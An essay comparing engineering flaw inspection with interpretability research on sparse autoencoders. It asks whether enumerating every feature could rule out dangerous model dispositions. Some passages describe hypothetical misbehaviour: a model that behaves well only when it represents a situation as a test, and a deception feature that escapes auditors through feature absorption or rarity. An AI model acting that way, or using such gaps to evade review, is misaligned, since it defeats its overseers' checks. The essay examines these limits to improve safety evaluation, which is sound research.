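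The size of a defect is harder to determine. An inspector can estimate it from the strength of the echo, but NTSB explains that she needs to compare that echo with one from a defect of known size. If she compares it with the wrong kind of defect, she may get the wrong size, and a tilted crack could look shallower than it is. EDF established the depth of the first cracks at Civaux by cutting the pipes and examining them under a microscope.

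She also has to recognise the signal as damage, which is where the Chooz inspections may have failed. The probability that an inspection reports a crack is

P(report) = P(signal) × P(judged relevant, given a signal)

In the invented example of 100 cracks, this is 0.6 × 1/6, or 10 percent. Better equipment raises the first factor, but if inspectors still dismiss five out of six signals, even a perfect instrument would raise the result to only about 17 percent. Perfect recognition with the original equipment would raise it to 60 percent.

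An inspection for listed flaws can also catch damage whose cause is not on the list. The macro-zone and the oxide particles were very different, and production inspectors detected neither, but both led to fatigue cracks. Inspecting the right place for cracks could have revealed either kind of damage before the part burst. This works because many things that weaken metal produce cracks, which often grow slowly enough for several inspections. It is probably the best reason to expect an inspection for defined flaws to catch unexpected problems. The same approach would work in a language model only if different problems left some common trace in the activations and researchers knew how to recognise it before the problems caused harm.

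### How engineers add to the list

The most common way to extend the list is to learn from a failure and check similar equipment. Between 1985 and 1995, cold dwell fatigue caused at least four incidents in General Electric engines whose compressor parts were made of another titanium alloy. Inspectors then examined a large share of the parts still in service and found cracks in 16 before they failed. EDF did much the same when it checked Chooz after Civaux. This method depends on at least one failure or lucky discovery, and on companies telling each other what they have found.

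Cutting up parts can reveal damage that no inspection can detect, but it can only be done to parts that are no longer needed. It can also miss something rare. After the A380 accident, investigators took other hubs forged from the same titanium bar out of service. Metallurgists examined the hub whose metal had been closest to the failed hub's in the bar and found no anomaly in its material. The macro-zone in the failed hub was exceptional even compared with those in other hubs from the same bar.

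Engineers can also inspect places where they expect to find nothing. France's programme for 2023 to 2025 covers every repaired weld on the safety injection and heat removal pipes that EDF cannot isolate from the main circuit, plus a sample of the other welds. EDF samples more heavily on the lines where current theory predicts stress corrosion, but it must also sample some welds on the others. If it inspected only the suspect pipes, every crack it found would be in a suspect pipe, and the results would seem to confirm the theory even if it were wrong. Another programme samples other stainless steel pipes, where the regulator still does not expect stress corrosion but no longer rules it out.

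A clean sample provides little reassurance unless the POD is known to be high. Suppose EDF chose 60 welds at random from the lines it considers safe, inspected them with a POD of 90 percent and found no cracks. It could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5.5 percent of the welds on those lines were cracked. If the POD were only 10 percent, EDF could not rule out, with the same confidence, that nearly half of those welds were cracked. If the POD were unknown, the sample would set no upper limit on the share of cracked welds.

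EDF can measure its POD for stress corrosion because the French programme is looking for a known kind of damage, though in unexpected places. EDF could not measure its POD for an entirely new kind of damage.

All these methods rely on experts to forecast where damage is likely, at least when choosing what to inspect first. Experts did not expect stress corrosion at Civaux or cold dwell fatigue in Ti-6-4, and they misjudged which welds were most sensitive to thermal fatigue. But we can't judge from these cases how often such forecasts are right, because investigators write long reports about failures, while a correct forecast that a pipe will stay sound attracts little attention.

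The French sampling could give a fairer test. Experts now think stress corrosion is more likely where hot and cold water form layers in a pipe and put extra stress on its welds. They came to this view because pipes with this layering had the most cracks, so those cracks can't also confirm it. Inspecting more welds can show whether the pattern holds. Some cracks have appeared in pipes without layering, including a few in welds that nobody had repaired. Early checks on other lines, where the experts expected no stress corrosion, found none.

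A forecast can also become less reliable as designs change. The belief that Ti-6-4 was safe rested partly on its many hours in service without an incident. Bigger engines need bigger fan hubs, which manufacturers forge from bigger pieces of titanium. Forging may work these pieces less thoroughly and leave larger macro-zones in the metal. The service record was therefore weaker evidence about larger hubs than about the parts it came from.

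Even after engineers identify a new kind of damage, they may struggle to reproduce it. After the A380 accident, the manufacturer tested titanium samples from similar hubs, holding the load for two minutes in each cycle. This shortened the samples' lives by a factor of about 6, but it would take a factor of 20 to explain the hub's failure. BEA points out that a small sample is less likely than a whole hub to contain a large macro-zone, and that loads in flight last longer than two minutes. The manufacturer is developing a model to predict the effect in full-sized parts.

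## The proposal to enumerate every feature

Engineers add to their list of known types of damage after a failure or a lucky discovery. Some interpretability researchers have instead proposed listing the parts of the network itself. If they could list and understand every feature, they would not have to guess beforehand what might be wrong with the model.

### Where the proposal comes from

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described the idea of enumerating every feature near the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which is mostly about superposition itself. They trained very small networks on made-up data, so they knew what the features were. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. It kept only the two most important features when many were active at once, but when features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in directions that interfered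 slightly with each other.

If every feature had its own neuron instead, researchers could go through the features by going through the neurons. This would give them what the paper calls "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A universal quantifier is the logical term for "every", as in "every feature of this model is harmless". Elhage and colleagues thought this would be a significant step towards showing that a model does not contain certain types of circuit, meaning groups of features and the connections through which some of them activate others. They also hoped it would help with "unknown unknowns", because a full list of features would in a sense cover everything the network does.

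"Toy Models of Superposition" did not claim to have a complete list of features for any large model. It considered training a model without superposition, finding the features of an ordinary model afterwards (which is what an SAE attempts), and combining the two approaches. All of these seemed possible for toy networks but very difficult for modern language models. The paper also said that the absence of a "deceptive behavior" feature was not quite the right thing to prove, because a model that represents the world has to represent the bad behaviour in it. A footnote suggests the subtler claim that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits.

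Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the idea a year later in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He starts from claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually deals in averages over a known range of inputs, but "never" also covers inputs that nobody has tried. He suggests that a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", but calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea", part of a research direction with a significant chance of not working.

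Olah would start from a network's parts rather than from a suspicion because so much of its computation correlates with any plausible guess that researchers can easily find evidence for a wrong one. Investigators of the Air France accident had the same trouble when they found scratches on the other fan hubs.

*Critiques of Interpretability*, a page from an AI safety textbook, calls the idea "enumerative safety" and argues against it. Olah's essay does not use that name.

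### What the argument needs

Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Olah set the argument out in steps. To conclude that a model has no dangerous disposition, meaning no tendency to act harmfully in some circumstances, they would need premises like these:

1. Every dangerous disposition shows up as a feature.
2. A finite list of the model's features exists.
3. Researchers can complete the list.
4. They can label each entry correctly.
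5. Danger is visible in single entries, not only in combinations.

If all five are true and a reviewer finds no dangerous entry, the model has no dangerous disposition, including kinds that nobody has imagined. Clean inspection results could not support such a claim about a weld. Enumeration is meant to avoid this problem by listing the harmless features too, so that nobody has to recognise a danger before the search begins.

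A conclusion about every feature requires a complete list. Suppose a model has 1,000 features and researchers have found 990. A reviewer can clear all 990 and still know nothing about the other ten. Even if she clears all 1,000, she can extend her conclusion to every disposition only if each disposition appears as a single feature on the list.

### Whether there is one list to complete

Whether a finite network has a finite list of features depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions without settling on one. The definition they had in mind is roughly that a feature is a property of the input for which a sufficiently large network would have a dedicated neuron. Under this definition, researchers would need to know something about larger models to list the features of one model.

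A finite list could also be very long. For their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues borrow a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It limits the number of features n to about

n ≤ c × m / (p × ln(1/p))

where m is the number of neurons, p is the probability that a given feature is active, and c is an unknown constant. If c were 1, a layer of 4,096 neurons could hold up to about 590,000 features that were each active on one input in a thousand. For features active on one input in a million, the limit would be about 300 million. Real language models do store information this rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that models know about some of them, although their names presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

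In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and Al Moubayed (2025) examine whether SAEs produce the kind of list that enumeration needs. They define canonical units as a unique and complete list of atomic features, meaning features that do not break down into others on the list.

Researchers tested completeness with SAE stitching, which moves entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these entries behaved much like entries the smaller SAE already had and could replace them. Others improved the smaller SAEs' performance when added, so the smaller SAEs must have been incomplete, lacking information that these entries captured.

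Stitching can show that a dictionary lacks some features, but not that it has them all. To test the largest dictionary, researchers would need a larger one, and even if that contained nothing new, both might lack the same features.

Leask and Al Moubayed trained a second SAE on the directions that the first had learned, to test whether the first SAE's entries were atomic. These entries were often combinations of more basic ones. An entry for the Byzantine Empire, for instance, might break down into "empires", "Greek" and "the Middle Ages". Making a dictionary larger had added entries without reaching the smallest units. Leask and Al Moubayed suggest that researchers either look for other methods of finding such units or choose a dictionary size that suits their task. Choosing a size is sensible for a particular task, but it doesn't help in an open search, where nobody knows how finely to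 divide the features to reveal an unknown danger.

A canonical list also has to be unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same model and data with different random seeds, which set a dictionary's starting values. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across seeds. The effect appeared in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. SAEs that keep only the K largest scores depended more on the seed than those that use a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not an "exhaustive and universal list" of the model's features.

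If two of these dictionaries have 30 percent of their entries in common, a reviewer who reads both has about 223,000 distinct entries to check. A reviewer with only one would miss about 92,000 of them. That reviewer may not be missing as much information as this suggests, because two dictionaries can divide the same information differently, as counties and postcodes divide the same country. But the reviewer would then have to ask whether a danger that is obvious under one division is also obvious under the other.

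She could also combine the lists. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two ways of doing this on three language models. In one, they averaged the outputs of SAEs trained from different seeds, which amounts to joining their dictionaries. In the other, they trained each new SAE on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. The combined dictionaries reconstructed the activations better than a single SAE with the same total number of entries, and they varied less between runs. This is good evidence that one SAE misses features that others can find, but it doesn't establish how many dictionaries she would have to join to include every feature.

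### Making the dictionaries agree

Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from the training method rather than the model. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect the encoder, which converts activations into dictionary entries in one quick step. Their method, ConSDL, instead searches separately for each input to find the sparse combination of entries that best rebuilds the activations. It then readjusts the active entries without the sparsity penalty. In the Byzantium example, the penalty lowered the active entry from 2 to 1.9, and this step would bring it back to 2. During training, ConSDL also discourages entries that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction, since they would be near-duplicates.

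Choi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations built from a known dictionary. When the dictionary had 3,072 equally common directions in a 768-dimensional space, an SAE that keeps the K largest scores recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between learned and true directions (1 means identical). With 12,288 true directions, the similarity fell to 0.18. ConSDL recovered the directions nearly perfectly in all 16 settings. But nobody knows which setting most resembles a real language model, so researchers can't tell from these tests how much of a real dictionary an ordinary SAE recovers.

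They then tested ConSDL on two image models and two small language models, with three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three seeds for each combination. Matched entries from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84 between their directions and an average correlation of 0.78 between their activity. These figures were 17.6 and 35.9 percent higher than the average for six kinds of SAE, and 1.9 and 13.3 percent higher than the best competitor on each measure. For one image model, about 9,000 of the 12,288 entries in a ConSDL dictionary reappeared with other seeds at a similarity above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for a standard SAE.

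So the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose found is probably not a fixed property of neural networks. But results can agree and still be incomplete, just as two technicians with the same probe can agree on every weld and miss the same cracks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that consistency alone does not show that a method has found the true features. In their artificial tests, the more consistent methods tended to recover more of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions. They have not shown that the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

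Better agreement also doesn't settle how finely to divide the features. One ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 entries had a single entry for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times larger had six corresponding entries, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Engineers likewise had to choose whether to count corrosion as one class of flaw or split it into pitting and general thinning.

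### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be a natural way to divide the features after all. Peng was also the first author of the paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. The theory supposes that a model's vector for a text x has the form

f(x) = A z(x)

where the columns of A are M fixed directions, called atoms, and z(x) records how active each atom is, with at most K active at once. If the directions are well-behaved and the texts are varied enough to explore every combination of K atoms, there is only one efficient dictionary. Any smaller dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once.

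They give the informal example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning. She could save effort by inventing one word for both. But to describe a tree standing alone, she would need a second word that cancels the pavement, so she might as well have separate words for "tree" and "pavement".

Real SAEs differ from one another, and Peng and colleagues explain this with a second result, which they call the recovery principle. A dictionary with too few entries for all the atoms finds the most common ones first. With the right level of sparsity and suitable texts, a dictionary of size m is sure to recover atom i if

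pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the probability that the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all atoms rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) falls and rarer atoms pass the test.

If the theory is right, many entries in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues used 90 million texts to train SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in all five larger ones. In a separate test, dictionaries trained on different collections of texts shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method of finding important directions, at most 15 percent were shared.

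These results are more favorable to enumeration than Paulo and Belrose's, because some features recur too often to be accidents of training. But 70 percent of 4,096 is only about 2,900 entries, or roughly 2 percent of the largest dictionary. The test does not show whether the other 128,000 would reappear in an even larger dictionary. The list also still depends on the texts, which is a problem for safety claims because Elhage and colleagues say such claims should hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

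Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical guarantee is weak. If the probability of an atom falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. A dictionary 32 times larger would then guarantee less than six times as many atoms. SAEs did much better in simulations, so the guaranteed number may be too low.

A bigger worry for an open search is that rare features are recovered last, and a disposition that appears only in unusual circumstances could depend on a very rare feature. A feature active in one text in ten million would turn up in only about nine of the 90 million texts. If two features always occurred together in those texts, no SAE could separate them. Peng and colleagues have also not yet tested the theory on the internal activations of language models that write text, which a safety review would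 need to examine.

Olah hoped that features would be universal, recurring across different networks, so that researchers could apply what they learned from one model to the next. Peng and colleagues found 11,000 matching features, or about 8 percent, between their largest dictionaries for the two embedding models. With a looser standard, they found 27,000. A reviewer could therefore reuse some labels from one model but would have to label most of the other model's features from scratch.

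### Whether the labels are right

An entry may fail to activate on some of what its label describes. One reason is feature absorption, in which a specific entry activates in place of a general one when both should activate. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for absorption in SAEs trained on images. A picture of a tennis racket should activate an entry for tennis as well as one for tennis rackets. With absorption, the tennis entry stays inactive, or becomes weaker as the racket entry becomes stronger. Grandien and colleagues found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies in current SAEs.

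Peng and colleagues give an example from text. In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, the entry for words starting with "a" was active on all the test words starting with "ah", but only 24 percent of those starting with "ab". A separate entry covered most of the "ab" words. In dictionaries of 512 and 131,072 entries, the "a" entry was active on more than 85 percent of the words in every group they list. Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to solve the problem. The problem also disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more entries at once.

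Suppose an entry labelled "deception" has the same fault. The reviewer checks whether it is active when the model answers auditors. It is inactive because another entry, which she has labelled "talking to auditors", has absorbed the cases in which the model deceives them. She therefore misses the problem even though both entries are on her list.

She also has many labels to check, since Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, has about 34 million entries. At one minute each, a person working without a break would need 65 years. Olah hopes that features come in families, such as "word X in language Y", so that a reviewer could understand the list like a large database, without reading every row. Peng and colleagues found some structure of this kind, with chains such as the one from food to potatoes to hash browns. AI systems could also do the labelling.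 Olah thinks this may be necessary, but he doubts whether we should trust AI to check other AI.

Even a correct label doesn't show whether an entry is dangerous, as with the one for bleach and ammonia. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, reports features in Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, deception, power seeking and dangerous information. These features influenced the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. But the researchers write that the mere existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They consider it more important to study when the features are active and which circuits they belong to. A reviewer who rejected every model with a feature for deception would reject any model that could understand a story about deception, such as *Othello*.

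### Harm composed from harmless parts

Even if the list is complete and every label is right, a reviewer who considers features one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose one feature represents which household chemicals react to produce poisonous gas, another how air moves through a building, and a third the need to finish an assignment despite obstacles. The reviewer would pass all three, since a model could use them to write safety leaflets, help an architect and keep working on a difficult bug. But if somebody asks the model to get everyone out of a building, it could combine the same features into a plan to fill the building with poisonous gas.

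In this example the goal is ordinary and the harm comes from the means. Someone defending enumeration could argue that the danger is in the goal, and that a goal to hurt people would have its own entry, which may be true of some other dangerous models.

A harder case for enumeration is two models with identical lists of features. Both have features for "this request is dangerous", "this is a test" and "refuse". In the first model, a dangerous request activates the refusal feature. In the second, it does so only if the model also represents the situation as a test, so the model behaves well during an examination and badly afterwards. A better dictionary of features would not help a reviewer tell the models apart, because they differ only in the connections between features.

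A concept can be present in a layer without having its own feature. In Olah's example from image models, a layer may have detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes but none for a dog's head. A probe can still detect dog heads accurately from that layer by combining the parts, but a reviewer who read the layer's features one by one would not find a dog head detector.

The macro-zone in the Air France fan hub was also a combination, in this case of grains clustered together. An inspector who catalogued the grains one by one, without comparing their positions and orientations, would not have found it.

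Reviewing combinations would take far longer than reviewing individual entries. A dictionary of 131,072 entries has about 8.6 billion pairs and 375 trillion groups of three. Most of these combinations never occur, and a reviewer could ignore any that did not appear in a large body of text. But her conclusion would then cover only the situations in that text, and enumeration was supposed to go beyond them.

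*Critiques of Interpretability* makes the objection more generally, arguing that high-level behaviours often drive risk and that focusing on individual features can miss them. It recommends behavioural testing and further training as often more effective. These methods catch harmful combinations only when they occur in situations that somebody has thought to test.

Another answer is to inspect circuits as well as features, which would reveal the difference between the two models above. Elhage and colleagues suggest this in their footnote, where they aim to show that features for deception take no part in "circuits X, Y and Z". But someone has to specify those circuits, and doing so defines flaw classes and turns the open search into a defined-class inspection. This could still be very useful, because researchers could build models with such circuits and measure how often they find them.

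Researchers could also look for structures larger than circuits. Olah compares much of the existing work to studying tiny veins, and asks whether networks have anything like a heart or a respiratory system. If a model had a recognisable structure for pursuing goals, a reviewer could study it directly, and would have far fewer structures to examine than features. In image models, related neurons tend to group together. Most of Olah's examples come from these models because superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models.

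This seems to be the best reply to the composition objection, since it involves looking for danger in how the parts work together. But it still requires a complete list, of structures rather than features, and nobody has shown how to tell when that list is complete.

### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and another author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He compares the long-term aim to a brain scan. Detecting most problems is a weaker goal than showing that every feature is harmless, and researchers might achieve it with an incomplete dictionary. To check whether they had, they would need to know how many problems the models contained. They could count problems that they had planted or already knew about, but this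 would give them a detection rate only for those problems.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued against relying on such a scan in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He wrote that current methods are imperfect, and that researchers who find no sign of deception have no good way to tell whether they missed it. He doesn't expect methods that study only a model's behaviour to be highly reliable either, so he recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of protection. For the same reason, nuclear operators carry out some inspections that they cannot qualify.

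Amodei and Nanda disagree about how reliable interpretability can become, but neither position requires a complete list of features. Amodei's target allows for some missed problems, and Nanda assumes some will be missed and wants other safeguards to catch them.

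## What a sparse dictionary leaves out

Researchers can measure part of what an incomplete dictionary misses by comparing its reconstruction with the original activations. But a dictionary can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly and still have no entry for a concept the model has learned. It can also have an entry that stays inactive when its concept is present, or one that corresponds to nothing the model has learned.

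### Unexplained variance

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. For each token, researchers take the squared distance between the activations x and the reconstruction x̂. They add up these distances and divide by the total variance, which is the sum of the squared distances between x and its average x̄:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 0. An SAE that ignored its input and always returned the average would score 1.

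Suppose the SAE for the earlier model with two neurons and three concepts has learned the directions for rabbits and the Byzantine Empire but not for meningitis. A text contains three tokens, one for each concept, all at strength 2. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the SAE reconstructs the rabbit and Byzantium tokens exactly. The meningitis token scores −1 on both learned directions, so the encoder sets both scores to zero and the reconstruction is (0, 0), with a squared error of 4. The total variance is 12, because the three tokens average to zero and each has a squared length of 4. The FVU is 4/12, or one third.

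Suppose a longer text has 499 tokens about rabbits, 499 about Byzantium and only two about meningitis. The same SAE leaves a squared error of 8 out of a total variance of about 3,000, so its FVU is less than 0.3 percent even though it has no entry for one of the model's three concepts.

Real dictionaries usually leave much more unexplained. In 2024, the three dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* left up to 35 percent of the variance in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet unexplained, with fewer than 300 entries active per token on average.

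Scores from 2026 vary widely. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its SAEs explained 80 to 90 percent of the variance in almost every model component it examined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied a public set of dictionaries from 2024 to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model with 26 layers. The fraction they left unexplained ranged from 6 percent at the first layer to 53 percent at a layer near the end.

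*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports the highest of these scores, with SAEs that explained more than 99.6 percent of the variance in a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Each SAE's dictionary had 114,688 entries and was trained on at most about 420,000 tokens, or fewer than four per entry, all from a narrow set of spatial reasoning tasks. The score is therefore weak evidence about how well the same dictionary would handle ordinary text.

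One direction in the activations can also dominate FVU. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses a second version of FVU that leaves out the direction with the most variance. If that direction accounts for 90 percent of the variance, and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly but rebuilds only half of the remaining variance, the ordinary FVU is 5 percent and the second version is 50 percent.

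Even an FVU of zero would not show that the entries mean anything. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry at a time, because it could have an entry for every possible state of the layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares SAE entries with predefined concepts. Ordinary SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but their entries matched the concepts less closely than those of SAEs trained with the concept labels. This is unsurprising, since the ordinary SAEs were trained without the labels, but it means that a good reconstruction score can't replace checking the entries.

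### Prediction loss and equivalent compute

FVU counts every part of the activations equally, whether or not the model uses it. To find out how much the missing part affects the model's predictions, researchers can replace x with x̂ while the model is running and measure how much the prediction loss rises. Prediction loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

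Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this with GPT-4. They trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens, using a layer about five sixths of the way through the model. They then had to decide what counted as a large rise in the loss.

Earlier researchers had compared the rise in loss with the rise caused by setting all the activations to zero. By this measure, the GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. Gao and colleagues consider the measure misleading, because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the activations are zero. A score of 98.2 percent would then correspond to a loss of 2.18, and that rise of 0.18 would mean that the model typically gives the correct token about 16 percent less probability than before.

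Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much compute a developer would need to train a language model with the same loss. For GPT-4 with the dictionary in place, it was 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. This figure is far lower than the same dictionary's score of 98.2 percent because small reductions in loss require large increases in compute.

The 10 percent figure measures the quality of average predictions. It does not mean that the dictionary lost 90 percent of GPT-4's knowledge, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute would share much of that knowledge. But the researchers replaced the activations at only one layer, and using dictionaries at every layer would probably lose more.

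Researchers who study circuits can avoid this loss by adding the error x − x̂ back to the reconstruction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does so at every layer, so the model's outputs are unchanged. Part of the computation then passes through the error vector, which has no dictionary entries or labels, so a reviewer can see how large it is but not what it represents.

### What the error consists of

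A larger dictionary reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries in which the error falls towards a floor as the number of entries grows. The fitted floor is about 20 percent of the variance with 32 active entries per token, and about 18 percent with 128. They had not expected a floor, and suggested that the activations might contain noise or some other structure that SAEs cannot learn.

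In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the variance that dictionaries leave unexplained, which they call dark matter. Using dictionaries for three open language models from Google and Meta, they computed the error vector x − x̂ for about 247,000 tokens. They used 150,000 of these tokens to fit a matrix that predicts the error from the original activations, and tested the matrix on the rest.

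The errors were not just random noise, since the matrix predicted about half of the error vector and a weighted sum of the activations predicted more than 90 percent of the variation in its squared length. Those are the summary figures; across all the dictionaries, the results ranged from 15 to 72 percent for the vector and from 70 to 95 percent for its squared length.

If a dictionary lacks one feature, and that feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, the error is the part of the activation x that points in that direction. Multiplying x by a fixed matrix gives exactly that part, so the error is predictable from x. Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that a matrix can predict from x "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

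Shrinkage, where an SAE makes its reconstructions too small, explains only some of the linear error. The reconstructions were about 10 percent too small, and if every one were too small by exactly that much, the error would be 0.1x, a linear function of x. But the predicted error would then point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity of 1, and the actual similarity was about 0.5.

As dictionaries grew while the number of active entries stayed the same, the linear error shrank. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues infer from this that the features a larger dictionary would learn are in the linear part. They also trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's error. The SAE for the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, against 59 percent for the nonlinear part, and its entries were about five percentage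 points more interpretable. These differences support the inference but are too small to rule out undiscovered features in the nonlinear part.

Nobody knows what most of the nonlinear error represents. It could be noise, features that the model combines other than by addition, or a result of the encoder choosing the wrong entries. To test the last possibility, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and searched separately for a good combination of entries for each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Choi and colleagues' ConSDL uses a similar search while learning the dictionary, so it might do better. Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the nonlinear error from dictionaries for earlier components of the network, and these explained 4 to 14 percent of it.

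The nonlinear error affects the model's behaviour. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. If the nonlinear error stays at the same level in even larger dictionaries, a reviewer could keep adding entries without ever covering this part of the computation. It may contain nothing dangerous, but she couldn't use the dictionary to check.

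Engels and colleagues found that large sparse dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so dictionaries of different sizes aren't independent checks.

### One token in ten million

Suppose a feature supplies 1 percent of the variance on the tokens where it is active, and that it is active on one token in ten million. If those tokens are otherwise typical, the feature's share of the total variance is

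0.01 × 0.0000001 = 0.000000001

or one part in a billion. A dictionary that rebuilt everything else would explain 99.9999999 percent of the variance without it. It could leave out a million such features and the score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

Prediction loss has the same weakness, because it is also an average over tokens. Suppose omitting the feature raises the loss by 5 on every token where it is active, making the correct token about 150 times less likely. The average loss would rise by 0.0000005, which no researcher would notice.

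The harm a feature can do doesn't shrink in the same way. In a service that processes a billion tokens a day, this feature would be active about 100 times a day. If it made the model insert a security hole into someone's software each time, it would create about 100 holes a day while accounting for only a billionth of the variance. The flaw in the American Airlines disk was only a few millimetres across, so it too would have had little effect on a measure of how much of the disk's metal was sound.

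A researcher could discard a good entry for a rare feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Gao and colleagues both classify an entry as dead if it is never active in a sample of ten million tokens. If a feature is active on one token in ten million and its occurrences are independent, its entry would be inactive throughout such a sample about 37 percent of the time.

SAE training minimises an average over tokens as well, so the same arithmetic affects which features a dictionary learns. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the loss as

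L = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of dictionary entries devoted to it, and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature when it is active. In the simplest case, every feature needs exactly one entry. An SAE with N entries then does best by learning the N most common features and ignoring the rest, however important the rest may be. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle likewise has common features coming first.

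### Which concepts get an entry

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested this by looking for entries for particular concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers gave the model a short phrase naming each concept, took the five entries that were most active on the last token, and had the model describe what each entry responds to. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

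In one test, researchers looked for the boroughs of London in sparse dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. A reviewer who took that dictionary as a full list of what the model knew about London would have missed the remaining boroughs.

The researchers then examined chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Concepts that came up often in the training text almost always had an entry, and rare ones usually did not. The threshold was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, but 65 percent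 were dead, which left about 12 million. A concept that appeared once in ten million tokens would therefore have had a roughly even chance of having an entry. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the researchers would expect to need about a billion working entries.

This relationship is approximate. The researchers counted a concept by searching for its name as a separate word, so they counted the verb "lead" as a mention of the element. They also couldn't separate the effect of the SAE's training text from that of the model's own, because the two were so similar. The distinction could matter a great deal in a safety review, because the SAE's text contained none of the conversations between a user and an assistant that Anthropic uses to train the model's behaviour. A disposition that appears only in such conversations might have been much rarer in the SAE's data than in use.

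A dictionary can also represent something that has no entry of its own by combining other entries. For example, an entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State together identify New York City. The boroughs without entries may have been present in the reconstruction as such combinations, like the dog's head in Olah's example.

The researchers thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of a full set of features. Chris Olah explains why in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The dictionary had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model could have a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. Olah uses "dark matter" for features that are too rare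 to find, whereas Engels and colleagues use it for all the variance that a dictionary fails to explain.

Olah considers rare features less important because they are uncommon. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain what a model usually does, but not if the aim is to find unknown flaws.

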